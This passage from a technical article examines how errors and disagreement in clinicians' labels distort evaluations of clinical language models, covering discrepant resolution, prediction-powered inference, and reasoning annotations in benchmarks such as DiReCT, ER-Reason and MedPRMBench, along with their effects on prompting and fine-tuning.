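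Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure agreement because no note had two independent readers. Twelve models had F1 scores between 70.3% and 72.5%. These scores may be close together because the models have similar abilities, or because errors in the labels limit all the scores. Omissions are a particular concern because if the student or the resident overlooked a condition, every model that found it lost precision.

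The design also makes it impossible to separate the annotator's effect on the labels from the hospital's. The resident recorded peptic ulcer disease in 23.5% of the MIMIC notes, while the student recorded it in 4.4% of the NIH notes. Differences in patients and note types could explain the gap, but the MIMIC rate is surprisingly high, and the resident may have used a broader definition.

If both annotators had labeled the same 20 randomly chosen notes from each hospital, their 1,160 pairs of labels would have been enough to show whether they applied similar standards. This would have added only about 10% to the work.

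### The bias from checking only disagreements

Many projects ask clinicians to review only the cases where a model and the existing label differ. Vedula, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Large Language Models for Efficient Clinical Information Extraction*, did this for small models that pick out medications, diseases and symptoms in text. Two fourth-year medical students, both co-authors, checked a random sample of each task's apparent errors:

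| Task | False positives reviewed | Test label was wrong | False negatives reviewed | Test label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medications | 116 | 63% | 57 | 21% |
| Diseases | 120 | 73% | 49 | 4% |
| Symptoms | 78 | 82% | 91 | 2% |

The medication texts were MIMIC-III discharge summaries and the symptom texts were cancer notes, but the disease texts were abstracts of research papers. Human annotators labeled the test data for all three tasks and seem to have missed far more terms than they wrongly marked, much like the neurologist in the multiple sclerosis study.

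Vedula and colleagues suggest that their reported precision and F1 may be lower bounds. For medications, the correction would raise precision from 89% to about 96%. But the students didn't check any cases where the model and the label agreed. Some terms that both marked may be wrong, which would lower precision, and both may have missed others, which would lower recall.

A simple example shows how large this bias can be. Suppose a yes-or-no test has 1,000 records, the model and the labels are each 90% accurate, and they share 60 errors:

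| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 860 | 40 |
| Model wrong | 40 | 60 |

The model matches the label on 920 of 1,000 records, so its measured accuracy is 92%. Clinicians review the 80 disagreements without making any mistakes. They find that the model was right in 40 of them and correct those labels, which raises the measured accuracy to 96%. The true figure is still 90%, because the 60 records where the model and the label share the same error still count as correct.

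The review raised the labels' accuracy from 90% to 94% but moved the model's measured accuracy further from its true accuracy. In a yes-or-no test, after a perfect review of the records where the model and the original label disagree, measured accuracy is always too high by the share of records where both were wrong.

Evaluators of diagnostic tests call this practice discrepant resolution. The FDA guidance says it can show which of two methods is right more often, but not by how much. The agency knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity from disagreements alone, even when the reviewer uses the best available method. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, says experts typically advise against it.

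Reviewing disagreements is still an efficient way to find bad labels when expert time is scarce, as it was for Ye and colleagues and for Park and colleagues.

### Adding a sample of agreements

To fix this, clinicians can also check a random sample of the agreements. In the example, they might review 200 of the 920 and find about 13 shared errors, which scales to about 60 across all 920 (13 / 200 × 920). The model would therefore be right on roughly 860 of the agreements and 40 of the disagreements, for an accuracy of 90%, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The clinicians would read 280 records (the 80 disagreements and the 200 sampled agreements) instead of all 1,000.

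They can't simply pool those 280 records. The model was right on only 81% of them, because the review included every disagreement but less than a quarter of the agreements. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* gives a method for estimating sensitivity and specificity from this kind of design, with approximate confidence intervals. The method doesn't assume independent errors.

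*The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) applied the same idea to labels that language models had given to health questions. Two physicians reviewed cases where two models agreed and cases where they disagreed. Across both groups combined, the labels' estimated accuracy was about 90% to 92%.

### How many records to check

If a team only wants to know how often its labels are wrong, it can have clinicians label a simple random sample. With 200 records and an error rate of 10%, the margin of error is:

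1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 200) = 0.042

If clinicians re-annotate a sample of 200 records and find label errors in 10% of them, the dataset's error rate is probably between 6% and 14%, a margin of about 4 points. With 50 records, the margin would be about 8 points, and reducing it to 2 would take about 800 records. A sample of 200 is enough to distinguish a 10% error rate from a 25% one, but not from an 8% one.

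Rare conditions need a larger random sample. If 5% of patients have pneumonia, a random 200 records will include only about ten cases, and each case that the labels miss lowers their measured sensitivity by about 10 percentage points. The team could instead sample more heavily from the records labelled positive and weight the results to match the full dataset. It would still need some records labelled negative to estimate how many cases the labels missed.

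Several labels from one note also provide less information than the same number from separate notes. The 1,700 labels in the multiple sclerosis study come from only 100 notes, and one confusing note could affect many of them. Hier and colleagues therefore resampled whole notes rather than single labels to calculate their confidence intervals.

Clinicians can take a long time to label even a few hundred records. *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes* recruited 15 clinicians over two years to label 300 samples from intensive care notes. Ten quit, partly because of the training required for access to MIMIC-III, and the labelling took about 15 months. The 300 samples were meant to be a pilot but became the final dataset.

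### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines a few expert labels with many cheap ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives its simplest form, which for a model's accuracy amounts to:

estimated accuracy = accuracy on the cheap labels − average overstatement by the cheap labels

Evaluators can estimate how much silver labels overstate a model's accuracy by using a random sample of records that have both kinds of label. Suppose a model scores 74% on 10,000 records with silver labels. Clinicians then label 200 records drawn at random from the same source. On these 200, the model is right 148 times by the silver labels and 140 times by the clinicians' labels. The silver labels overstate its accuracy on the sample by 8 / 200, or 4 points, so its estimated accuracy on the 10,000 records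 is 70%.

The clinicians' 200 labels alone would also give 70%, but with a margin of error of 6.4 points. If the silver and expert labels lead to different verdicts on only 12 of the 200 records, combining them reduces the margin to 3.5 points. Clinicians would have to label about 675 records to get the same precision without the silver labels.

The method estimates the model's accuracy correctly on average even if the silver labels are biased. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, it doesn't require the labels' sensitivity and specificity or assume that their errors are independent of the model's. Any overlap in errors already shows up in the records that have both labels.

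The benefit can disappear when the model is very accurate and the silver labels are not. Suppose the model is right on 182 of the 200 records by the clinicians' labels and on 172 by the silver labels, and the two sets of labels disagree about whether it is right on 18 records. The combined margin is 4.2 points, slightly wider than the 4.0 from the clinicians' labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that gives the silver labels an adjustable weight. With the best weight, about 0.47 here, the margin falls to about 3.3 points.

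*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for calculating how many expert labels a study needs. The expert sample has to be random, so it can't consist only of cases with disagreements. The method also can't correct clinicians' mistakes.

### Keeping the disagreement

Adjudication gives each record a single label, which can hide how uncertain that label was. Under a majority vote, a three-to-two "yes" produces the same label as a unanimous one. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) examines the 500 Stanford chest X-ray studies that five radiologists labelled independently. For atelectasis, all five said "yes" in 32 studies and "no" in 200. They were split on the other 268, more than half.

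Researchers can use the votes themselves as the reference. If three of five radiologists see atelectasis, a model could earn 0.6 of a point for "yes" and 0.4 for "no". The best possible score is then below 100%, and the gap between the two is the part of a model's shortfall that comes from disagreement among the experts.

However, some split votes come from oversights rather than differences of opinion. The neurologist in the multiple sclerosis study accepted 57 features on a second reading, and many of these were probably oversights. Scoring them as half true would treat oversights as medical uncertainty. It is better to let annotators correct their oversights first and then keep any remaining disagreement.

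Some disagreement also comes from the material that annotators receive. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 physician judgements of whether AI replies to health questions met a stated criterion. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences in their overall strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in their grades, so replacing the strictest or most lenient graders would have made little difference.

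Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement. Questions that were uncertain only because the medicine is unsettled produced no more disagreement than questions with no uncertainty. If the same is true of hospital records, giving annotators more of the chart could resolve some disputes. But the effect explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest had no identifiable cause. Most cases also had only two graders, so some disagreements may have been simple lapses.

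Another option is to report a model's accuracy separately for unanimous and split cases. A wrong answer is more worrying when all the clinicians agreed on another answer. But the unanimous cases are likely to be the easiest, so testing only on them would overstate how well the model would perform in practice.

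## Recording the reasoning behind a clinician's label

When two clinicians label the same record differently, the labels don't show why. One of them may have missed a line in the note, or both may have read it and judged it differently. A chain-of-thought annotation records the reasoning as well as the label, which helps a reviewer tell an oversight from a difference of opinion. A full one has four parts:

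- the evidence, quoted from the record
- the inferences the clinician drew from it
- the alternatives the clinician considered, and why they rejected them
- the label

Quotations let a reviewer check each claim against the record. Recording the rejected alternatives matters because a wrong label often has some evidence in its favour. Shortness of breath, for example, supports both pneumonia and heart failure, so a clinician who cites it for pneumonia should also explain why heart failure is less likely.

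### A fall at home

Suppose a triage note describes a 67-year-old woman who tripped on a rug. Her left wrist is swollen, with pain of 4 out of 10. She also bumped her head, and she takes warfarin, a blood thinner. She is alert and her vital signs are normal. Two clinicians independently assign an ESI level from the note and write down their reasoning at each decision point.

| | Clinician A | Clinician B |
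|---|---|---|
| Life-saving intervention? | "Alert", normal vital signs: no | "Alert", normal vital signs: no |
| High-risk situation? | "Wrist swollen", pain 4 out of 10: no | "Bumped her head", "takes warfarin": possible bleeding inside the skull, so yes |
| Resources needed? | Wrist X-ray: one | Not reached |
| Alternative rejected | Level 5, because she needs an X-ray | Level 4, which would fit the wrist injury alone |
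| Label | 4 | 2 |

A reviewer who reads the reasoning can see that clinician A, who chose level 4, never mentions the head injury or the warfarin. A blow to the head can cause dangerous bleeding in someone on a blood thinner, even if she seems well at first, so level 4 is a label error. With only the labels, a 4 and a 2 would look like an ordinary disagreement about urgency. If A had written "minor bump, no symptoms, low risk", the reviewer would have had to settle a medical judgement rather than correct an oversight.

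The written steps are even more useful when only one clinician labels each record. If A were the only labeler, the 4 would go into the test set unquestioned, and a model that accounted for the warfarin and answered 2 would be marked wrong. Anyone who compared A's written reasoning with the note could catch the mistake.

Recorded reasoning can also reveal that a clinician reached the correct label by mistake. A third clinician might choose level 2 after misreading the pain score as 9 out of 10. That label would match B's and raise measured agreement, even though the third clinician had also missed the danger.

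### Working back from the discharge diagnosis

In *DiReCT*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024) collected reasoning of this kind for 511 MIMIC-IV notes covering 25 disease categories. Nine physicians annotated the notes, and three senior specialists checked the results for accuracy and completeness. A model receives six parts of each note, including the symptoms, physical examination and test results, after the team has removed any text that reveals the main discharge diagnosis.

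Specialists turned clinical guidelines into a diagram for each disease category, and the annotators followed its stages. For the 71-year-old man with heart failure, swollen ankles would support "suspected heart failure". A high level of NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, would support "strongly suspected heart failure", and an abnormal ultrasound would support "heart failure". The share of blood his heart pumps out with each beat would then determine the type of heart failure. At each stage, the annotators copied an observation from the note and explained how it supported that stage. They recorded 8.5 observations per note on average.

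The annotators knew the discharge diagnosis and looked for evidence for each stage leading to it. The format has no place for alternative diagnoses that were rejected, so it is more useful for explaining a diagnosis than for questioning it.

In 73 of the 511 notes, the evidence for the final diagnosis was missing, and the annotators added one plausible finding to each. For example, when a patient with bacterial pneumonia had a blank sputum culture result, they added a line reporting bacteria. Wang and colleagues suspect that MIMIC had lost some results, and they list every addition in a public file. But a blank could also mean that nobody had done the test. Although the team had tried to pick notes with complete evidence, the original text didn't support the label in one note out of seven.

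GPT-4 Turbo, by now an old model, reached the correct final diagnosis in 24 of the 73 original notes and in 40 after the additions. Some of the 24 correct diagnoses rested on poor evidence, such as a cough taken as proof of bacterial pneumonia. In another 7 of the original notes, the model stopped before reaching a final diagnosis. That seems reasonable when the evidence is missing, but the test counts it as a failure.

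Wang and colleagues score a model's reasoning by comparing its observations with the annotators'. Suppose the annotators list 8 observations, the model lists 10, and 5 appear in both lists. The two lists then contain 13 different observations, so the observation score is 5/13, or 38%. If the model also gives a matching rationale and links the observation to the same stage for 3 of the 5 shared observations, its explanation score is 3/13, or 23%.

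GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B both named the correct diagnosis in about 61% of notes when given the order of the diagnostic stages but not the criteria for each. Their explanation scores were 21.0% and 12.4%, respectively, a difference that would not have shown up if only the diagnoses had been scored.

The annotations can also help locate a mistake. In one note about a stroke caused by bleeding, GPT-4 gave little weight to a hematoma (a collection of blood) in the brain and instead treated a brief loss of vision as proof of a stroke caused by a clot. In the guideline diagram, the loss of vision supports only a suspected stroke.

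Wang and colleagues used an LLM judge, Llama 3 8B, to determine which observations and rationales matched. On 100 samples, it agreed with the majority view of three physicians on 88.7% of observations and 83.5% of rationales. (The published confidence interval for observations, 84.4% to 87.8%, doesn't contain 88.7%, so one of these figures must be wrong.) The judge's instructions are strict about wording, so a model can lose points for correct reasoning if it states it tersely. In one of their examples, "possible symptom" of high blood pressure doesn't match a rationale that calls headache a common symptom of it, because the shorter version doesn't name the headache.

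### Updating a diagnosis as evidence arrives

ER-Reason records how physicians change their minds as they learn more about a patient. Its documentation (Molina, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026) lists 25,174 notes from 3,984 emergency visits by 3,437 patients at the University of California, San Francisco. The dataset has two kinds of physician-written reasoning.

The first is a set of 72 full rationales that emergency residents and attending physicians wrote while working through cases in a custom application. Each physician listed the diagnoses to rule out, based on the patient's complaint, demographics and a one-line summary. They then listed the factors that would narrow down those diagnoses, and wrote a treatment plan based on the history and examination.

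*ER-REASON* (Mehandru, Zack and colleagues, 2025) originally scored models against these rationales using a program that converts medical terms to standard concepts. A model's score was the share of the physician's concepts that also appeared in its answer. This method handles synonyms well because "CAD" and "coronary artery disease" become the same concept. But it doesn't penalise extra concepts or account for how concepts relate to each other. If a physician wrote that a blood clot in the lung was unlikely and the model wrote that it was likely, the model would still get credit for mentioning the clot.

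The second kind of reasoning covers 194 visits and uses the script concordance test, a method from medical education. Each case has up to five possible diagnoses and reveals the evidence in steps, with 787 steps across all cases. At each step, a physician scores how the new evidence changes the likelihood of a diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). The physician also re-ranks the diagnoses, and the published data include a short reason for each score. Unlike DiReCT's format, the test shows which evidence counted against a diagnosis.

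Two attending physicians scored each step independently, and a third settled disagreements. The first two gave the same score only 52.6% of the time. Some of their disagreements were presumably between "somewhat" and "much" more likely, which matter less than disagreements about direction.

Without the physicians' reasons, the eight models tested had weighted kappas between 0.54 and 0.69 against the adjudicated scores. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so these figures can't be compared with the physicians' 52.6%. The models chose the correct final diagnosis in 50% to 70% of cases, sometimes through faulty reasoning. In one published example, GPT-5.2 Thinking named the right disease although some of its intermediate updates were wrong.

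Mehandru and colleagues also measured whether each model was consistent with itself. Whenever GPT-5.2 scored a diagnosis as more or less likely, it moved that diagnosis in the same direction in its ranking, but its kappa with the physicians was only 0.68. Consistency checks are easy to automate, but they are a poor substitute for checking whether an explanation is right.

### Finding planted mistakes

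In a third approach, clinicians check reasoning instead of writing it. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to test process reward models, which score each step of reasoning instead of only the final answer. The test set has 6,500 questions and 113,910 labelled steps. Each question has one correct chain of reasoning and one containing deliberate errors.

The questions come from published case reports, exams and research papers, not hospital charts. The case reports, drawn from a dataset called MedCaseReasoning, supply 3,711 of the 6,500 test questions (57%) and 3,244 of the 6,870 training questions (47%). The paper classes the reasoning that comes with these cases as expert-authored. Language models generated the reasoning for the exam and research-paper questions, which come from six other datasets.

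Language models then inserted errors of 14 types, such as removing a safety check, inventing a test result or ignoring an allergy. In one example, the altered reasoning includes an invented blood test result but still reaches the correct diagnosis, so checking only the answer would miss the error.

A group of 86 physicians from leading Chinese hospitals reviewed 14,982 candidates. For each candidate, one physician judged the original reasoning and the proposed error labels and corrected them where necessary. A different physician checked the result in nearly all cases. The checkers changed 17.1% of the records.

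Zheng and colleagues had two physicians independently annotate 1,000 of the candidates, all from the published cases. The physicians agreed on 84.7% of 5,763 steps, with a kappa of 0.691, but both saw the same proposed labels, so anchoring may have raised their agreement.

Three language models, rather than a third physician, voted on whether each physician's correction was justified, and a correction needed two votes. The models couldn't rewrite a label, but when they rejected a correction, Zheng and colleagues dropped the whole candidate, which removed 1,600 candidates, more than a tenth of the total. Some of those corrections were probably mistaken or too fussy. Others may have fixed real errors that only a physician noticed, and those candidates would be the most valuable items in a test of language models. The published data include the physicians' original annotations and the votes,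 so other researchers can check.

The vote may also favour models that took part in it. GPT-5.4 voted and scored highest of the 20 models that Zheng and colleagues prompted to find errors. But Gemini 3.1 Pro also voted and scored well below several models that didn't, so any advantage wasn't enough to guarantee a high score.

The main score averages two F1 figures, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognising correct steps. Both are needed because a model can catch most wrong steps by calling most steps wrong. QwQ-32B did this in the altered chains, where it caught 85.7% of the wrong steps, more than GPT-5.4's 79.0%, but accepted only 15.9% of the correct ones. Even GPT-5.4 rejected about a quarter of the correct steps, so its verdicts on a clinician's reasoning would need checking.

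Omissions are harder to find than false statements. A model that Zheng and colleagues trained to find reasoning errors caught 97.5% of the steps with a wrong number but only 53.4% of those where the reasoning had skipped something it needed to establish first. Clinician A's failure to mention the warfarin is much closer to the second kind of error.

### Who writes the reasoning

Clinicians can write the reasoning themselves, edit a model's draft, or let a model write it all. The size of these projects gives a rough idea of the effort required, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

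| Method | Clinicians' work | Coverage in these projects | Main source of anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from scratch | Read the record and write every step | 72 full rationales in ER-Reason, 511 notes in DiReCT | The diagnosis, if the clinician knows it |
| Drafted by a model, then edited | Read the draft, check it and correct it | 14,982 candidates reviewed for MedPRMBench | The draft |
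| Generated by a model alone | None | Limited mainly by computing cost | The reference label, if the model has to match it |

Having clinicians write out their reasoning from scratch is the best way to find out what they noticed, but it covers few patients. The 72 full rationales in ER-Reason cover under 2% of its visits. Clinicians may also skip steps that seem obvious to them, which leaves gaps for a reader or a model.

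Clinicians can cover far more cases by editing drafts than by writing the reasoning from scratch. Drafts had little effect on the pathologists who edited data from cancer reports, but an argument about a diagnosis leaves more room for influence. A fluent draft that covers only the wrist injury could lead a busy clinician to approve level 4 without going back to the note. A project could measure this influence by having clinicians write the reasoning without a draft for a random sample of the same records.

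Physicians in the MedPRMBench project found errors in 17.7% of the expert-authored reasoning and 5.3% of the model-generated reasoning. This difference doesn't show that models reason better than experts, because the two kinds of reasoning answered different questions, and Zheng and colleagues kept a model's reasoning only if it reached the reference answer. Polished text may also make errors harder to spot.

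Keeping only the reasoning that reaches the reference answer is sensible when the answers are reliable, as they usually are for exam questions, but it could do harm with hospital labels. Suppose the triage level on file for the woman with the wrist injury is 4. A model writes several chains of reasoning, and the filter discards every one that mentions the warfarin and reaches level 2. It keeps the first that omits the warfarin and reaches level 4. The dataset then pairs a wrong label with a plausible argument for it, and a reader would probably trust that label more than one recorded without reasoning.

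### Reasons written after the decision

A rationale written after a decision may not describe how the clinician made it. A triage nurse decides within minutes, partly from how the patient looks and moves. An hour later she may remember only the facts that fit her decision. An annotator who never met the patient can argue for or against the nurse's label but can't report her reasoning.

Knowing the outcome makes this worse. Suppose a scan later shows bleeding in the woman's skull. An annotator who has seen the scan will almost certainly mention the warfarin and call the danger obvious, while one who has only the triage note might miss it, as clinician A did. The first annotation would be medically correct but make the case look easier than it was at triage.

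DiReCT's annotators started from the discharge diagnosis, so they already knew the answer when they recorded the reasoning. The step-by-step cases in ER-Reason reveal the evidence gradually, but Molina and colleagues say that physicians built them from the emergency doctor's note and the final diagnosis. Someone who knew the answer therefore chose which evidence to show and in what order. The dataset's 72 full rationales are closer to a real decision because the physicians listed the possible diagnoses before moving on to the treatment plan, but these physicians still started from a summary that the treating doctor wrote.

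Emergency doctors often explain in their notes which diagnoses they considered and why they ruled them out, because the next doctor needs to know. This makes the notes a useful record of their reasoning at the time of the visit, although Mehandru and colleagues point out that busy doctors leave much of it out.

A rationale written later can still help check a label. To decide whether level 4 was right, a reviewer needs to know whether the note supports it, not what the nurse was thinking. The difference between the rationale and the nurse's actual reasoning matters more if researchers present the rationale as a record of how clinicians think or train a model to imitate it. For those uses, annotators should see only what was available at the time of the original decision and write their reasons before they learn the outcome.

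### Several valid paths to one label

Two clinicians can choose the same correct label for different reasons. The 71-year-old man arrived with a fever, shortness of breath and a heart rate of 104. One clinician might judge him high-risk because of his age, fever and breathlessness, and assign level 2 at the second decision point. Another might not consider him high-risk, but count blood tests and an X-ray as two resources and then choose level 2 because of his heart rate.

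Both routes are defensible, but they share no evidence. If the first clinician's reasoning were the reference, a model that followed the second route would get the label right but score zero for its observations under DiReCT's method.

DiReCT's results suggest that this affects real scores. When GPT-4 Turbo received the full guideline diagrams, its diagnostic accuracy was 61.1% and its explanation score was 27.3%. When it received only a list of possible diagnoses, its accuracy rose slightly to 63.6%, but its explanation score fell to 7.4%. Wang and colleagues caution that the prompts also differed, but the model can hardly have become so much worse at reasoning while diagnosing just as well. The explanation score probably depends partly on whether a model follows the diagram's stages and describes them in similar terms.

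One remedy is to collect reasoning from several clinicians and score a model against the closest match. This is fairer, but it multiplies the work of collecting reasoning, which is already the most expensive step, and it can still miss valid reasoning that none of them gave.

Another approach is to judge each step on its own merits, as MedPRMBench does. Under its guidelines, more than one course can be reasonable, such as surgery or focused radiation for some early cancers, and dismissing a reasonable alternative counts as an error. The judge must therefore know enough medicine to recognise an unfamiliar but valid argument, and must also notice what the argument leaves out.

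For triage, a simpler check may be enough. Clinicians could list the few facts that any sound argument must address, such as the head injury and the warfarin, without prescribing the rest of the reasoning. A model's argument for level 2 would then lose marks if it never mentioned the warfarin.

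## Reasoning annotations in few-shot prompts and fine-tuning

Developers can also use written reasoning to teach a model. They can put a few annotated records in the prompt (few-shot prompting) or use many of them to change the model's parameters (fine-tuning).

### Two ways to use an annotation

A few-shot triage prompt with one solved example might look like this:

| Part of the prompt | Text |
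|---|---|
| Instruction | Assign an ESI level from 1 to 5. |
| Example: record | Woman, 67, tripped on a rug. Left wrist swollen, pain 4 out of 10. Bumped her head. Takes warfarin. Alert, normal vital signs. |
| Example: reasoning | No life-saving intervention needed. A blow to the head on a blood thinner could mean bleeding inside the skull, so this is high-risk. The wrist alone would fit level 4. |
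| Example: answer | 2 |
| New record | Man, 71, fever and shortness of breath. Heart rate 104, oxygen saturation 93%. |

The model continues the text with its own reasoning and a level for the man. If the developer deletes the reasoning row, the prompt is still few-shot, but the example shows only a record and its answer.

For fine-tuning, call the record x, the reasoning r and the label y. Label-only training adjusts the model's parameters to raise log P(y | x), the log of the probability that the model assigns to the recorded label given the record. Training on reasoning raises the probability of the reasoning and the label together:

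log P(r, y | x) = log P(r | x) + log P(y | x, r)

The first term rewards the model for reproducing the annotator's reasoning, and the second for giving the label after that reasoning. Training usually adds up these terms token by token, so if the reasoning has 80 tokens and the label has one, nearly all of the sum concerns the reasoning. In training, the model always predicts the label from the annotator's reasoning, but for a new patient it has to use its own.

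Asking a model to reason step by step involves no annotations. The prompt contains no solved examples, the model's parameters don't change, and the model produces the reasoning itself. A poor result from such a prompt therefore isn't evidence against clinicians' annotations.

### Examples help, step-by-step instructions mostly don't

For BRIDGE, the collection of 87 clinical text tasks, Wu and colleagues ran each of their 95 models in three ways. The first prompt had only the instructions and the record, the second also told the model to explain its reasoning before answering, and the third included five solved examples. They picked the examples at random from outside the test set, and each example had a record and an answer but no reasoning. These are the overall scores, out of 100, for some of the better models, all from 2024 or 2025:

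| Model | Instructions only | Step by step | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43.8 | 40.5 | 55.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.8 | 43.3 | 53.4 |
| GPT-4o | 44.2 | 40.7 | 52.6 |
| MedGemma 27B | 40.8 | 38.2 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.2 | 42.1 | 51.4 |

The examples raised the scores of 91 of the 95 models, 64 of which improved by more than a fifth. The gains were large on tasks that extract facts from text, probably because the examples show what the annotators counted as a fact. This is useful, but it also teaches the models the annotators' conventions, whether or not those conventions are sound. Some of the gain may come from formatting, because the examples show the right format and, on classification tasks, the scoring program replaced any answer in the wrong format with a random label.

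An overlapping team examined the step-by-step results more closely in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025). They report that 82 of the 95 models scored lower when they had to explain their reasoning first, while the other 13 gained at most 2.2 points. The BRIDGE paper reports that 11 models improved, rather than 13. Weaker models tended to lose more, and Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B lost 8.7 points. The direction of the effect stayed the same when the team reworded the prompts in four ways for four of the models.

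These scores are averages over 87 tasks, which range from classifying a note to summarising it, so they don't show that reasoning hurts on every task. Wu, Xie and colleagues suspect that tasks with many measurements and abbreviations suffer most from it. Reasoning that ended in a wrong answer contained more numbers, units and shorthand, such as "plt" for platelet count, than reasoning that ended in a right one. This is only suggestive, because records full of laboratory values may be harder with or without reasoning.

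Their analysis of length controls for difficulty better. For four models, they sorted the records by how much reasoning the model wrote, then compared its step-by-step answers with its direct answers to the same records. GPT-4o's relative loss with step-by-step answers grew from roughly 5% on the records where it wrote least to 15% on those where it wrote most. In the BRIDGE paper, however, recent large models that wrote more did better on English classification tasks. Both findings can be true, because a stronger model may write more in general, while any one model writes most on the records that are hard for it.

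The team also used OpenAI's o3 to check for faults in the reasoning of four models on three MIMIC tasks, one on predicting death and two on diagnosis. It found unsupported claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's reasoning and in 23% to 28% of the other three models'. A clinical expert who reviewed 200 items agreed with at least 97% of the faults o3 flagged in each category, but that figure doesn't show how many faults o3 missed. The expert noticed that models sometimes treated a patient's past condition as current.

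Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about reasoning in general. Some of the models, such as DeepSeek-R1, already reason before every answer, so the prompt only asked them for a further explanation. The experiment also used BRIDGE's labels, which nobody re-annotated, so a model that reasoned its way to the correct answer would lose a point wherever the label was wrong.

Neither paper tested solved examples that include reasoning. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) did, but its models used a person's coded health history instead of clinical notes to estimate the chance of a dementia diagnosis within five years. Without examples, the average AUROC was 0.552, barely better than guessing, and an instruction to reason step by step raised it only to 0.563. Five examples with reasoning written by GPT-5.4 raised it to 0.648.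 The study did not test the same five examples without the reasoning, so the gain could come from the examples alone.

### Fine-tuning on published cases

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built *MedCaseReasoning*, the largest collection of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning, from open-access journal case reports. They started with 98,994 reports and kept those that discussed alternative diagnoses. OpenAI's o4-mini split each report into a case description, the clinicians' reasoning and the final diagnosis. After further filtering by language models, 14,489 cases remained. Four physicians reviewed 100 of them and found the reasoning faithful and relevant in 93%. In 92%, they found that the diagnosis was faithful to the report and could reasonably be inferred from the case description.

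The team fine-tuned three small open-weight models on the training cases. Each model first rewrote the listed reasons as connected prose, so that no knowledge from a stronger model was added. The table gives results on 897 test cases. "Ten attempts" counts a case as correct if at least one of ten answers was correct. The paper calls this "10-shot", although the prompt contains no examples. The last column is the share of the authors' reasons that also appeared in the model's reasoning.

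| Model | First attempt, before → after | Ten attempts, before → after | Authors' reasons covered, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.1% → 27.8% | 33.2% → 47.9% | 45.1% → 48.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.4% → 24.9% | 28.7% → 42.5% | 32.4% → 48.6% |
| MedReason 8B | 24.8% → 30.3% | 38.2% → 50.1% | 40.7% → 52.2% |

(The abstract gives average relative gains of 29% for accuracy and 41% for reasons covered, but according to the table these figures are swapped.) The models also improved on 302 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which were not in the training data, although MedReason's first-attempt accuracy there rose by only one point.

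The gains are real, but the experiment doesn't show that the reasoning caused them, because no model was trained on the same cases with only the diagnosis. Training on some 13,000 cases, even without the reasoning, might have produced much of the improvement. Case reports also differ from hospital notes. Doctors choose unusual patients for case reports and write them after they know the outcome, with the relevant findings already selected. Discharge summaries are messier, and usually no editor or reviewer has checked the diagnosis.

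### The same labels, with and without reasoning

*MERLIN-DDx* (Frick, Fast and colleagues, 2026) used 10,400 hospital stays from MIMIC-IV and cut each discharge summary down to what staff would have known on admission. Three language models then wrote reasoning in stages, from symptoms to possible diagnoses to ICD codes. A program kept the reasoning if its answer agreed closely enough with a reference. For the last stage, the reference was the list of recorded discharge codes.

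The team fine-tuned Qwen3 models of four sizes on this reasoning, and also trained each size on the same cases and codes without it. The table shows how well the models predicted the discharge codes of 2,184 test stays. Macro-F1 averages the F1 of each code, so a rare code counts as much as a common one. Micro-F1 pools all the codes, so common ones affect the score most.

| Model size | Macro-F1, labels only | Macro-F1, with reasoning | Micro-F1, labels only | Micro-F1, with reasoning |
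|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 3.5 | 10.4 | 33.4 | 43.6 |
| 8 billion | 11.3 | 13.0 | 44.1 | 39.8 |
| 14 billion | 14.5 | 18.2 | 47.0 | 48.8 |
| 32 billion | 16.6 | 20.9 | 47.3 | 50.7 |

Reasoning annotations raised macro-F1 at every model size, and in the three larger models they helped most on codes that appeared 10 to 99 times in the training data. They lowered the micro-F1 of the 8-billion-parameter model. The team repeated the training only at that size, with three runs of each kind, so the differences at other sizes could partly reflect chance in a single run.

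It is less clear that the models learned to reason better. Two clinicians rated explanations for 42 admissions without knowing where each one came from. They judged about 92% of the diagnosis explanations valid, but found that only 67% of the ICD code explanations supported the specific code. Explanations that had passed the program's check were no better than those that had failed it. Yet in a separate comparison of 8-billion-parameter models, stricter checking raised macro-F1 to 16.0, compared with 13.1 for unchecked reasoning and 12.5 for labels alone. The check selects explanations that agree with the recorded codes, and the test also measures agreement with those codes. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning how Beth Israel codes its patients, much as small triage models may have learned its nurses' habits.

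Of the 2,184 test stays, 390 (18%) belong to patients who also have a stay in the training data. For these patients, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model found 67% of the chronic conditions recorded in their training stay and 25% of those that weren't. Frick and colleagues interpret this as a sign of memorisation. Long-standing conditions may also be easier to find in the notes, but the model's gains on codes for such conditions, compared with its performance before fine-tuning, persisted when the team removed the shared patients.

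Su and colleagues found the opposite effect in their dementia study. They trained two models in 504 configurations, varying the amount of data and the settings. Models trained to give only the label had an average AUROC of 0.734. Those trained to write an explanation before the label averaged 0.604, or 0.592 when the explanation was in numbered steps. The gap widened with more training data.

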